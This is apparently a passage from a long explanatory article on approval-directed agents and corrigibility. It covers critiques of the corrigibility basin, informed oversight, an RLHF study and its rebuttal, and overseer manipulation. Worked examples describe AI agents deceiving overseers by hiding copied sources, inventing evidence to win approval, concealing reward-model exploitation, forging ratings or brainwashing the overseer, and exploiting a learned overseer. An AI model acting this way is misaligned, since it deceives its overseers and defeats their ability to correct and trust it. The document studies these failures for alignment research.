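Neither AI in this game selects an action for its effect on the world. Hugh does all of the planning, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely. Eva adds some protection because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so she can treat a catastrophic action as a sign that Arthur produced it. But Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know what will fool her, and experiments with adversarial networks had shown that the two models need to be roughly equal in strength. The result would also need further bootstrapping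 to reach Arthur's full abilities, and Christiano was less confident in this step than he was for approval-directed agents. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that researchers already do something similar without a formal game when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

Researchers disagree about whether a very capable imitator would be safe. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a good imitator of human decisions would have to reproduce the planning behind them, and so might become a planner itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction. Their conclusion applies to systems trained to imitate people, but not to the maximizing methods that Christiano fell back on when exact imitation was impossible.

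### What "narrow", "short-term" and "on reflection" mean

When Christiano named the family, he admitted that he could not say exactly what separated its members from ordinary goal-directed agents. In his chess example, a player may prefer to castle now, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for their research team by winning, and to lead a fulfilling life, with each preference broader than the last. The scale also extends to narrower questions, such as which steps of thought the player should use to find a move. Christiano was unsure where on this scale errors become dangerous, or where learning becomes practical.

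His vocabulary caused confusion for years. He later said that he had used "narrow" only to describe a kind of value learning, as opposed to the ambitious kind, and never to describe a kind of preference. When a reader pointed to the post on act-based agents, he conceded that he had used "narrow" there to mean what he now called "short-term", and apologized. *What is narrow value learning?* uses the word in a different way, for learning that gives sensible results within a particular domain. Learning which foods someone likes is very narrow in this sense, while learning their life goals is much less so.

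In the later usage, an act-based agent follows its user's short-term preferences-on-reflection. "Short-term" refers to what the preference is about, which is what should happen next. "On reflection" refers to how the user arrives at it, which may take a long time. One participant in the discussion illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go:

- Its long-term preference is to win the game.
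- Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network suggests at first glance.
- Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it settles on after a very large search through possible continuations.

If the search is any good, more searching brings the program's evaluation of a move closer to the true probability of winning after that move. Long-term considerations therefore still influence short-term preferences, because anyone who reflects on the next move will think about where it leads.

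A preference-as-elicited is what the user would say if asked now, in contrast to a preference-on-reflection. Christiano needed the reflective kind because some of the most important preferences make little sense otherwise. For example, a user may want to be well informed and in control, but a misinformed user can't tell that they are misinformed, so an agent that went by their present answers might leave them in ignorance. Christiano also allowed that a person's considered wishes might turn out to be selfish and opposed to their present values, and he left open whether any process of reflection finds what people really want.

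Another worry is that helping with short-term aims does not go far enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and eventually people would want to use that ability. Christiano offered several replies in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. People's immediate aims already include gaining resources, understanding the world better and keeping control of their machines, and an AI could pursue these with all its ingenuity. It could also help people deliberate by removing errors they would recognize as errors, even if it had no view about their ultimate values. People working with such assistants might also form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own. He acknowledged that the relationship between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not well understood.

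### Whether an act-based agent is a genie

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes a genie, which carries out commands, from a sovereign, which acts on its own judgment to pursue long-range objectives. In an online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that a genie leaves the long-range thinking to its programmers, who give it short-term goals, whereas an act-based agent has to predict that thinking internally. Christiano replied that if a genie is a machine that relies on people to find short-term steps towards long-term value, then all act-based agents are genies. However, he disliked the term and insisted that "people" must mean people helped by other such machines.

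They disagreed about whether it matters that a real person gives the commands. Christiano thought it added little safety and required far too many human decisions. If a genie needs ten human decisions, and people need a genie's help with each one, the next level down requires a hundred decisions and the one after that a thousand. He proposed turning any safe genie into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie consults one with a small probability and otherwise acts on its prediction of what they would say. His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie would avoid catastrophe unless it predicted wrongly or the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, if the human behaved sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe that the original would have avoided.

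Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, but he pointed out that an error can be obvious to a person and still be a reasonable inference from the data. In his example, a person looks into nine barrels and says "red" each time. The AI cannot see inside, so it predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which holds white balls. He also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose an operator gives a vital warning about once in 100 rounds. Silence is the best guess for any single round, so a system that always makes the best guess will never give the warning. If each round independently has a 1 per cent chance of a warning, a real operator would give at least one in 100 rounds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

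Yudkowsky thought it might be much easier to build a cautious genie than a reliable predictor of human judgment. A genie that tries to have little impact could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about how AI burrito-making affects society in the long term. Christiano doubted that anyone could specify such caution without predicting what the user would count as harm, so each thought the other's design depended on the harder problem. Christiano was asking which prediction errors would lead a machine to pursue alien goals intelligently, and he thought ordinary misunderstandings of people would not. But Yudkowsky did not think anyone had yet described an approval-based design that could be fatal only if it made a prediction error.

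### Why small errors were expected to stay small

The general argument for robustness is that an agent can misunderstand its user in many ways and still behave acceptably. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of its killing them, would not do so in its place, and do not want it done. It can guess almost as easily that they want to be asked when it is unsure. *Act based agents* places the right behaviour in "a massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater consults the user, does not manipulate them, and improves over time.

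In his 2014 essay, Christiano tests this by supposing that Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates proposals superficially. A goal-directed agent given a careless statement of Hugh's values would vigorously pursue those values as stated and would have reason to hide the mistake. The approval-directed Arthur would just do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved actions that concealed the problem. Similarly, if Arthur is more intelligent than Hugh expected, the immediate result is some wasted intelligence.

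The example is convincing when Arthur considers only a few ordinary proposals, but weaker when he searches widely, because a careless Hugh may give his highest rating to a harmful proposal that looks excellent. Apathy also makes Hugh slower to notice problems. The agent therefore fails gracefully only if the overseer's faults leave his ability to detect trouble mostly intact.

Christiano's hope of avoiding lock-in also depends on the overseer's judgment. An approval-directed agent will look for flaws in its own design if the overseer wants it to, but the overseer could still approve an irreversible mistake.

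Whether an act-based agent protects its present preferences depends, as with the off-switch, on what its overseer, Hugh, wants. If he wants a future version to remain correctable, the agent has reason to build it that way. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) therefore treats act-based agents as a general exception to AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that machines will resist changes to their goals. Omohundro regarded agents with preferences about their own utility functions as a somewhat pathological case, but Christiano suspected that they would be typical of powerful AI.

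### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

The 2017 essay goes further, claiming that corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that agents that start near it tend to move closer. An agent ordinarily wants its successors to share its own preferences, so it passes on any distortion in them. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences instead, and even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. Christiano compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

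A simple calculation shows what the claim amounts to. Let eₙ be the error in generation n of an AI system. Suppose each generation corrects a fraction c of the error it inherits, and each redesign adds a new error d:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c) · eₙ + d

If the initial error is 10, d is 1 and c is one half, the error falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and settles at d/c = 2. If the system corrects nothing, the error grows to 11, 12, 13 and so on. The basin consists of the starting errors for which c stays comfortably above zero. (The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured c for a real system.)

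Christiano distinguished this from corrigibility that an agent adopts as a means to an end. Suppose an agent accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and thinks correction will serve them. A slight difference in values could then make the two adversaries, and the agent would stop accepting correction just when it was needed. He saw the same weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine treats human values as unknown and infers them from behaviour. If the machine infers values in a slightly wrong way, its conclusions will differ from what the overseer would decide on reflection.

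He warned at the start of the essay that it was "rambling", and he called the picture a simplification and not at all formal. Some tiny changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it stop being corrigible, so designers have to make sure the likely changes are harmless. The argument mostly concerns situations like those in training. It does not address the reliability of the learned predictor, for which he looked to adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. He thought there was about an even chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and plays an important role in analysing AI systems.

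### Objections to the basin

Yudkowsky objected to the original post on the grounds that an agent might learn the wrong generalization about people. For example, it might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but use a utility function or decision theory slightly different from theirs. It could then predict approval for an action that kills its users, because that action scores highest by its own version. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, though he admitted that it might look comical only because people are good at predicting people. In the 2017 essay he argued that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than devising the plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive Hugh should also be able to predict his objection. He expected engineers to see evidence on this long before machines became superintelligent.

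The reply covers an agent's knowledge of the overseer, but a strong search can make a small error large. Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, commented that actions near "good enough" ones may well be good if the agent draws them from the range of things people do. An agent that looks for the highest predicted approval may leave that range and find an extreme action whose approval it predicts wrongly. Suppose Arthur considers actions of equal real merit, and its estimates of their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the action that looks best will appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is if Arthur considers 100 actions, and nearly 4.9 if it considers a million.

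One remedy is to keep the agent close to an imitation of human behaviour, which limits how far it searches. Christiano thought such methods might help but were tricky, and that designers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. A reader of *Corrigibility* suggested that Arthur should expect to overestimate approval and so consider fewer alternatives. Another reader pointed out that a benign agent could still reach a terrible state through a series of steps, even if people preferred the result of each step to what came before. The argument for the basin does not rule this out, because it does not show that no such path exists.

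Other critics doubt that the basin exists in the form Christiano described. A modern AI model has millions or billions of adjustable parameters, and a true basin would have to pull the system back from errors in every direction. Defenders reply that these directions are not independent, because training and redesign probably change a system in only a few typical ways. Max Harms, whose 2024 proposal Corrigibility as Singular Target builds on the same idea, later raised a related difficulty in his own work. Two systems can be similarly corrigible but built very differently. A nearly corrigible agent might therefore need an almost entirely new design to improve, and a change that large could move it out of the basin.

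Jeremy Gillen makes the most detailed recent case against relying on the basin, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares the task to building a new type of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builder can find and fix every leak, but the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and building one requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for the situation in an AI laboratory after a system has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

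He expects testing to remove the visible faults and then "run out of fuel". For instance, an agent might seek approval from an imagined overseer, but consult it only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. This agent would look fine in early tests, but would stop consulting the overseer once it knew more than anyone. Engineers usually deal with bad behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data, which may remove the cause or only teach the system to pass the test. In the calculation above, c is high for visible errors and may be zero for the rest.

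Gillen accepts that better tools for inspecting AI systems would improve the odds somewhat. He doubts that slow, continuous testing during deployment would be enough, because a system at or above the level of a human researcher could recognize a test and pass it. The system's honesty would help less than one might hope, since it would also be guessing about how it will change. He concludes that this path is close to guaranteed to fail by imagining hidden flaws in hypothetical designs and judging how likely they are, a method he acknowledges is open to bias in both directions. He still identifies a real gap in the 2017 essay, which explains why an agent would want to correct its errors but not how it would find them all.

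### The argument in recent work on deferring to AI

The basin matters more now that researchers are planning for a time when people can no longer check most of what AI systems do. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over to AIs virtually all the work of building successor systems, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The hope is for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs to take over improve the alignment and wisdom of the next ones. The systems would stay corrigible to some group of people or human institution, and each generation would refine that corrigibility.

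This asks for more than Christiano's version did. A corrigible agent with poor judgment can still cause a disaster, so the systems must also be wise and competent enough to manage the handover and must pass on these qualities, all under time pressure because rival projects may be advancing too. Redwood Research calls the extra effort needed to stay in the basin a tax, and says it could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on making the systems more capable. The post tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. Most of the post sets aside the possibility that the AIs are secretly scheming against their users.

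The post expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to enter. If it does not exist, people could still hand other tasks to AI systems, but could not rely on those systems to make further deference safe. The evidence is still mostly argument, as in 2017, although the proposed use is now much closer to practice.

Steven Byrnes defends a smaller part of the original idea in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). He rejects the training methods that Christiano later developed for such agents, but he thinks human pride shows that something like approval-direction can work in a capable mind. His example is Alex, who admires an honest friend and wants the friend's approval. Alex could get it by tricking the friend into thinking him honest, but when he considers the plan, he imagines the friend being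 appalled by it. This imagined disapproval stops him, even though the real friend would approve of him if the trick worked.

Byrnes offers this as an example to study and says he has no plan for building such a system. An AI would have to evaluate billions or trillions of possible plans, so it would need a learned substitute for the human overseer, and he does not know what would happen where the substitute and the real person disagree. A commenter raised a similar concern about Alex, whose imagined friend might approve of something that is not good, with nothing to correct the error. Byrnes also leaves open how the AI would judge ideas its overseer does not know about. If an AI designing futuristic nanotechnology considers a line of research that its overseer has never heard of, a faithful model of that overseer would have no basis for rating it.

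## What the overseer cannot foresee or does not know

Byrnes's nanotechnology example illustrates a limit that Christiano acknowledged from the start. In *Approval directed agents*, he wrote that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two sets the quality of the result. Hugh can't rate a good plan that Arthur never thinks of, and Arthur drops any good plan whose merit Hugh would not see, because Arthur predicts a low rating.

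Hugh may be unable to predict an action's consequences even when he has all the relevant facts. He may also reason perfectly well but lack a fact that Arthur has, such as the source of a paragraph in Arthur's report. Better reasoning would make up for poor foresight, but it would not tell Hugh the paragraph's source.

### The weaker of the two sets the ceiling

An Arthur that predicts Hugh's ratings perfectly is only as capable as Hugh, unless it can use its extra intelligence to explain things to him. A famous move in Go illustrates this limit. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder. After the game they recognized it as brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses Move 37 as an example of an action whose value no human overseer could have predicted. An approval-directed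 Go player whose overseer judged moves by looking at the board would have expected a poor rating for Move 37 and played something else.

AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because winning and losing define success in Go perfectly. Few tasks outside games have a score like that. When an agent does something incomprehensible in an ordinary task, it may have found an excellent strategy that people had missed, or a bad one in unfamiliar territory where the reward no longer tracks what people want. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart, or even notice that they are facing one. They picture a spotlight on the strategies that human experts understand. Approval keeps the agent inside the spotlight, so the agent also misses any brilliant strategies outside it.

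Christiano later used the example of a particle accelerator to describe the same choice. An AI proposes a design and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse, they permanently give up much of what the AI could have done for them.

If Hugh learned the new physics first and rated the plan afterwards, the agent would be working for his future approval and would have a reason to influence the future Hugh. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski presented approval-direction as a way around this, because the agent maximizes approval of each action instead of planning to maximize approval overall. But he saw new problems in how to trust the learned model of human evaluation and how to compete with systems that plan ahead.

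Byrnes developed the comparison in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. In his version, the agent judges plans with a model of the present overseer, who would object to a plan to brainwash him. But this makes the overseer part of the agent's thinking rather than its surroundings, and ties the agent much more closely to what he knows today. In the nanotechnology example, the AI's plan depends on a concept that Hugh does not yet have. If the model of Hugh rates the plan low, the agent may abandon useful research, and if it rates the plan high, the rating has no basis.

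One reader replied that the AI did not start with the concept either. It must have built the concept from others that are closer to what people understand, so designers could reward it for explanations that the simulated overseer can follow well enough to rerun the experiments. If the AI can't produce such an explanation, the concept may be nonsense, and Hugh should reject the plan. This seems a good answer when the chain of ideas is short, but it is weaker for something like Move 37, whose full justification may be an enormous number of possible continuations with no summary that would convince a person.

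Another reader asked whether people face the same limit, and whether this is why someone like John von Neumann goes into mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, rather than philosophy or long-term strategy. Byrnes thought this was part of the reason, but that such people also enjoy mathematics. The limit is probably much higher for some tasks than for others. Hugh can check a proof line by line even if he could never have found it, but he has no comparably easy way to check a thirty-year plan for an industry.

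### How much lost performance would count as failure

An agent that gives up a few brilliant moves could still be worth having. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano judges the agent by whether it can do whatever people can automate, at not much more than the usual cost.

His definition of "can automate" makes the test strict. It covers any task that some system does in a setting that doesn't make the task easier, for instance when doing it is the best way to earn money. In Go, the approval-directed agent would have to play about as well as AlphaGo at about the same cost.

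Part of the cost comes from the overseer. Suppose choosing an action costs c, reviewing one costs k times as much, and the system sends a fraction f of its actions for review. The average cost of an action is then

c · (1 + f · k)

In the earlier illustration of the 2015 protocol, the operator saw 50 of 100,000 proposals, so f is 0.0005. If a review costs 1,000 times as much as choosing an action, oversight adds 50 per cent to the total cost. If it costs 100,000 times as much, as it could easily do when an expert spends an afternoon reviewing what a computer chose in a moment, the total is 51 times c. Careful oversight is therefore affordable only if the agent can learn from very few ratings.

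When the operator can't judge by results, she has to rely on the agent's explanations. Christiano wrote that the agent must then learn to behave well from feedback on its explanations alone, and that the operator and her AI helpers must learn to judge those explanations with no outside source to correct them. He added that a person with an AI is "as smart as" the AI in a trivial sense (presumably because she could just do whatever it recommends), but that the proposal needs something stronger.

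Christiano thought one of the most salient concerns about the 2015 proposal was that requiring human understanding would reduce performance. A year earlier, he had been "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents would be as useful as goal-directed ones even without an extremely powerful overseer.

### Ways to raise the ceiling, and what they cost

He was optimistic because the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can be much more capable than the actual Hugh.

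The simplest improvement is to give the hypothetical Hugh more time. He might come to appreciate a strange Go move if he studied it for a year, and he wouldn't actually have to spend that year if Arthur could predict his conclusion. But if Arthur can't predict what a year of study would reveal, the extra time doesn't improve its decision. Long reflection could also change Hugh, who might even become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred a few hours, which is safer but leaves much less time to understand a difficult plan.

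An overseer who judged Move 37 after the game would have approved it, because experts had seen its value by then. Rating actions after seeing their results requires far less foresight, and it lets the agent learn strategies that nobody would have approved in advance. But the agent is then learning from outcomes again, including outcomes that only look good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude any approval that depends on observing what the agent's action led to. They found that when approval did depend on outcomes, agents could return to multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a reward the designer would reject. By judging in hindsight, the overseer also loses some control over how the agent reasons, since in Oesterheld's model the agent's own decision theory determines its choices once the overseer can see the results.

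Hugh could also have assistants and powerful computers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects. These are too slow to guide an agent as it acts, but they can supply ratings for training beforehand. In the formula above, such methods make k very large, so designers can use them for only a tiny share of actions. Human assistants may miss the same things Hugh does. AI assistants might not, but Hugh has to know whether to trust them. In 2015, Christiano knew of no research on using one generation of a learning system to help people understand the next.

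Christiano's most ambitious suggestion was to have Hugh rate small steps inside Arthur's thinking. In chess, Hugh could rate the program's choices about how to explore continuations instead of its final move. He may not see that a queen sacrifice wins, but he can agree that it makes sense to examine forcing moves first and to follow a promising line a little further. If Arthur makes billions of such choices every second, and Hugh has (hypothetically) thought hard about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. It may make decisions too subtle for him to understand, which Christiano considered an advantage.

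A Go player built this way might well find Move 37. Hugh would have approved the search that led to the move without approving the move itself. But he would lose the power to reject a final action because it makes no sense to him, which was much of the reason for wanting his approval. He would have to trust that good steps add up to a good decision. Even if he misjudged only one step in a million, an agent taking a billion steps a second would take a thousand misjudged steps every second. Many might be harmless, but Christiano offered no general way to tell which.

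The agent would also need ratings to learn from, and Christiano pointed out that examples of what a user approves of are far scarcer than examples of what causes what. He thought ordinary techniques could deal with this. In his own programming, for example, he had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when it was unsure. That works because he understood both methods. But a neural network's internal steps are mostly multiplications and additions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a person has little basis for preferring one step to another.

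### When the agent knows something the overseer does not

Even if Hugh is better than Arthur at everything, so that foresight is no longer a problem, he can still approve the wrong action. Christiano's example is a request for original art. Hugh may be an excellent critic, but he can't judge whether a work is original without knowing what Arthur drew on to make it. If Arthur copies an obscure short story, Hugh may admire the prose and give it a high rating because he has never read the original. The problem of giving the overseer everything the agent knows that is relevant to its action is called informed oversight.

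*Informed oversight* (LessWrong user jessicat, 2016) states the problem more exactly. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A and wants it to choose an output y that scores well on some measure U. B cannot observe U(y), so it gives A a reward B(y) based on its own estimate. This works if the estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict whether it is too high or too low. A's best way to earn reward is then to do as well as it can on U. But A may have thoughts while choosing y that B never has, and A can then know that B's estimate is too high.

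One of jessicat's examples is a Sudoku with many solutions. A solves the puzzle and gives B only some of the numbers. B wants numbers that belong to a complete solution. It can find complete solutions itself, but most of them don't match A's numbers, so it can't tell whether those numbers belong to one. In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect the messages, it has to give every cat picture the same score, so the reward doesn't discourage them.

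Cryptography provides the clearest example. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If A produces a string of digits, A knows whether it made the string by applying such a function to an input that begins with 111. B may be unable to tell, even if it is considerably more intelligent than A.

The result depends on how the designers define approval. In Christiano's natural-language version, approval is the rating Hugh would give the action if he "understood the current situation", which would include knowing that the story is a copy. An Arthur that estimated this rating honestly would expect it to be low. But if Arthur learns from ratings that a real Hugh enters, it learns how Hugh rates a copied story when he doesn't know it is copied.

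### Why approval can reward silence

Suppose Arthur can either write an original story that Hugh would rate at 0.3 or copy one that Hugh would rate at 0.9 if he thought it was original. Hugh gives a copy 0 if he finds out, which happens with probability q. Copying then has an expected rating of 0.9 × (1 − q), which is higher than 0.3 whenever q is below two-thirds. Changing the characters' names, or leaving the source out of its account of how it worked, would raise Arthur's expected rating further by lowering q. Training can strengthen these habits even if Arthur has no prior wish to deceive anyone. More active ways of influencing Hugh would be a further danger.

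One remedy is to reward the agent for explaining its actions. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses a proposal Christiano raised in which the agent chooses an action and an explanation together. Its reward is the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is about the action. Saunders objects that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating.

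The short story shows how. Suppose Hugh would never discover the copying by himself, and a full explanation earns a bonus b:

| What Arthur does | Rating | Bonus | Total if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and says so | 0 | b | 0.5 |
| Writes an original and explains it | 0.3 | b | 0.8 |
| Copies and says nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Arthur does best by copying and saying nothing as long as b is below 0.6. The designers could raise the bonus, but if it is much larger than the rating, Arthur has a reason to prefer actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good. Somebody also has to measure how informative the explanation is. If Hugh does this himself, he may give the full bonus to an appealing account of Arthur's inspirations, because he can't see what it leaves out.

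### What transparency would have to supply

If explanations are unreliable, the overseer could try to look at the agent's thinking directly. jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes as well as its output, so that B's estimate can draw on everything A used. But B would then have to understand how A's mind works, and jessicat would prefer a solution that assumes little about this. A narrower idea is to make A use a provably random method to produce its output, which would rule out a hidden pattern in the cryptographic case. This doesn't extend well to other problems, and it wouldn't help with a short story.

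How much Hugh can see depends on where Arthur keeps its knowledge. If Arthur looks things up in an external memory, Hugh can check which stories it consulted. But training may have stored the story in Arthur's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. In that case there is no record of a lookup, and Hugh would need tools that could find the story in the weights and show that it influenced the output.

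Even this might not be enough, because training leaves an agent with many general patterns as well as particular facts, and some of these patterns may affect its choices without appearing as a recognizable thought. Hugh could look for the patterns in the same training data, but he might not find all the ones Arthur picked up. A complete solution would probably have to show how the agent came to know things as well as what it is thinking now.

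Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read it. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

Researchers have also built models with secrets to test methods for finding those secrets. In an earlier exercise, four human teams investigated a language model that developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which are learned stand-ins for human raters, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of this model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Researchers can use such a model to test whether a tool finds a planted secret, but they wouldn't learn much from it about how often ordinary training produces secrets.

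### Evidence that models can become more convincing without becoming more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on ordinary training, though the experiment is disputed. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at persuading people that it has done the task. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the language model learns to score highly with the reward model.

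They used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards. For the reading task, the team tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

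Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
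|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote less readable code, which could pass all of an evaluator's tests and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified deliberately planted flaws in an earlier model almost perfectly, but here it did no better than chance.

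Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The program had cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model could not have determined the right answer from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passage. When neither the model nor its judge has enough information to determine the answer, training can teach the model little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

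They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not fully explain the misleading behaviour in the original experiment.

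The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. They answered that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, had an AI model search the original code. The model also found the truncated inputs, along with other possible bugs that the commenter had not checked.

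The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues had a tight computing budget and reran only one of the three settings. They did not repeat the human study. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of the answers, but they did not retrain the model without these limits. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment measures how strong the incentive is in normal practice.

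For approval-directed agents, the dispute strengthens the case for informed oversight. The reading model learned to persuade when its judge could not see the passage. Accuracy and reward rose together in the rerun, where both model and judge could read it, although other things had also changed. But most of the time the original model's input lacked the answer, so the model had no answer to hide. Testing the situation in Arthur's copied story would instead require an agent that has the decisive fact and an overseer who does not. The evaluators also had only minutes to decide, whereas Christiano's Hugh is supposed to consider each action at length.

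## Manipulation and corruption of the overseer

When Arthur submits a copied short story, it exploits Hugh's ignorance but doesn't change Hugh. Arthur could also raise its ratings by changing him, for example through flattery or fear, or by taking control of the terminal where he enters his scores. Approval-direction has a defence against this because Arthur goes by Hugh's judgment from before the action, when Hugh would object to such a plan.

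### Why it helps to ask the present overseer

Wireheading is when an agent takes over the signal that is supposed to measure its success. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski divided it into an easy problem and a hard one. Byrnes sets out the argument in four steps in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*:

1. An agent tries to maximize the output of a utility function. It can do this by editing the function so that it always gives a high number.
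2. Designers have the agent evaluate its plans with the function as it stands now. The plan to edit the function gets a low score, which solves the easy problem.
3. Designers want the agent to serve a person, so they have it maximize that person's evaluation. The agent can now score well by deceiving or manipulating the person, which is the hard problem.
4. Designers have the agent evaluate its plans by the judgment of the person as they are now. The plan to brainwash them gets a low score, because they have not yet been brainwashed.

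For example, Hugh might rate an honest report at 0.7. Arthur could instead spend a month making Hugh so easy to please that he rates everything at 1. An agent that maximizes next month's ratings would choose the second plan. An approval-directed Arthur would choose the honest report, because today's Hugh would rate the second plan close to 0.

This works without a list of forbidden tricks. Demski contrasts it with penalizing an agent for interfering with its reward. With such penalties, designers would have to anticipate every kind of interference, because the penalties stay fixed as the agent gets smarter.

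Hugh does have to understand the plan, though. If Arthur describes a month of flattery as "regular positive updates", he may well approve it.

### When a learned model replaces the overseer

A capable agent may consider billions of plans, so a learned model has to judge them in Hugh's place. Demski's discussion of a related problem shows how such a model can fit every example and still be wrong. He imagines teaching a system to build bridges from examples that people have labelled. The system is meant to learn what a bridge is, but it could instead learn that a bridge is whatever its trainers label as one. That idea fits the labels at least as well, and more examples can't rule it out, because an example could contradict it only if the trainers labelled the same thing both ways.

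Ratings have the same ambiguity. "What Hugh thinks of the action" and "the number in the ratings database" match on every example as long as nobody interferes with the database. A model that had learned to predict the number would give a high score to a plan to alter the database to show a high rating.

Demski tentatively suggests having people judge examples set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. For instance, Hugh could rate a story in which an agent forges his ratings. The database in the story would show a 1, but Hugh would enter a 0. People would also need to understand what the system had learned, which Demski regards as a large problem in its own right.

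Even a model with the right concept may have weak points. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that safety plans are especially sensitive to these weak points when a learned overseer gives the main system its feedback, as in RLHF. The main system can then raise its training score by exploiting the overseer. It can do this without seeing how the overseer works, since human researchers have fooled many models they could not inspect. The routine procedure that adjusts a network's weights to increase its reward may produce the attack, so no clever attacker is needed.

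### Attacks through the review

When a real person supplies the ratings, she sees some of the agent's proposals. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent then has an incentive to manipulate people only through the actions it shows them, not through those it carries out. But training would favour proposals that distort a reviewer's judgment as soon as she looks at them. Christiano acknowledged that some safety researchers considered this a fatal objection.

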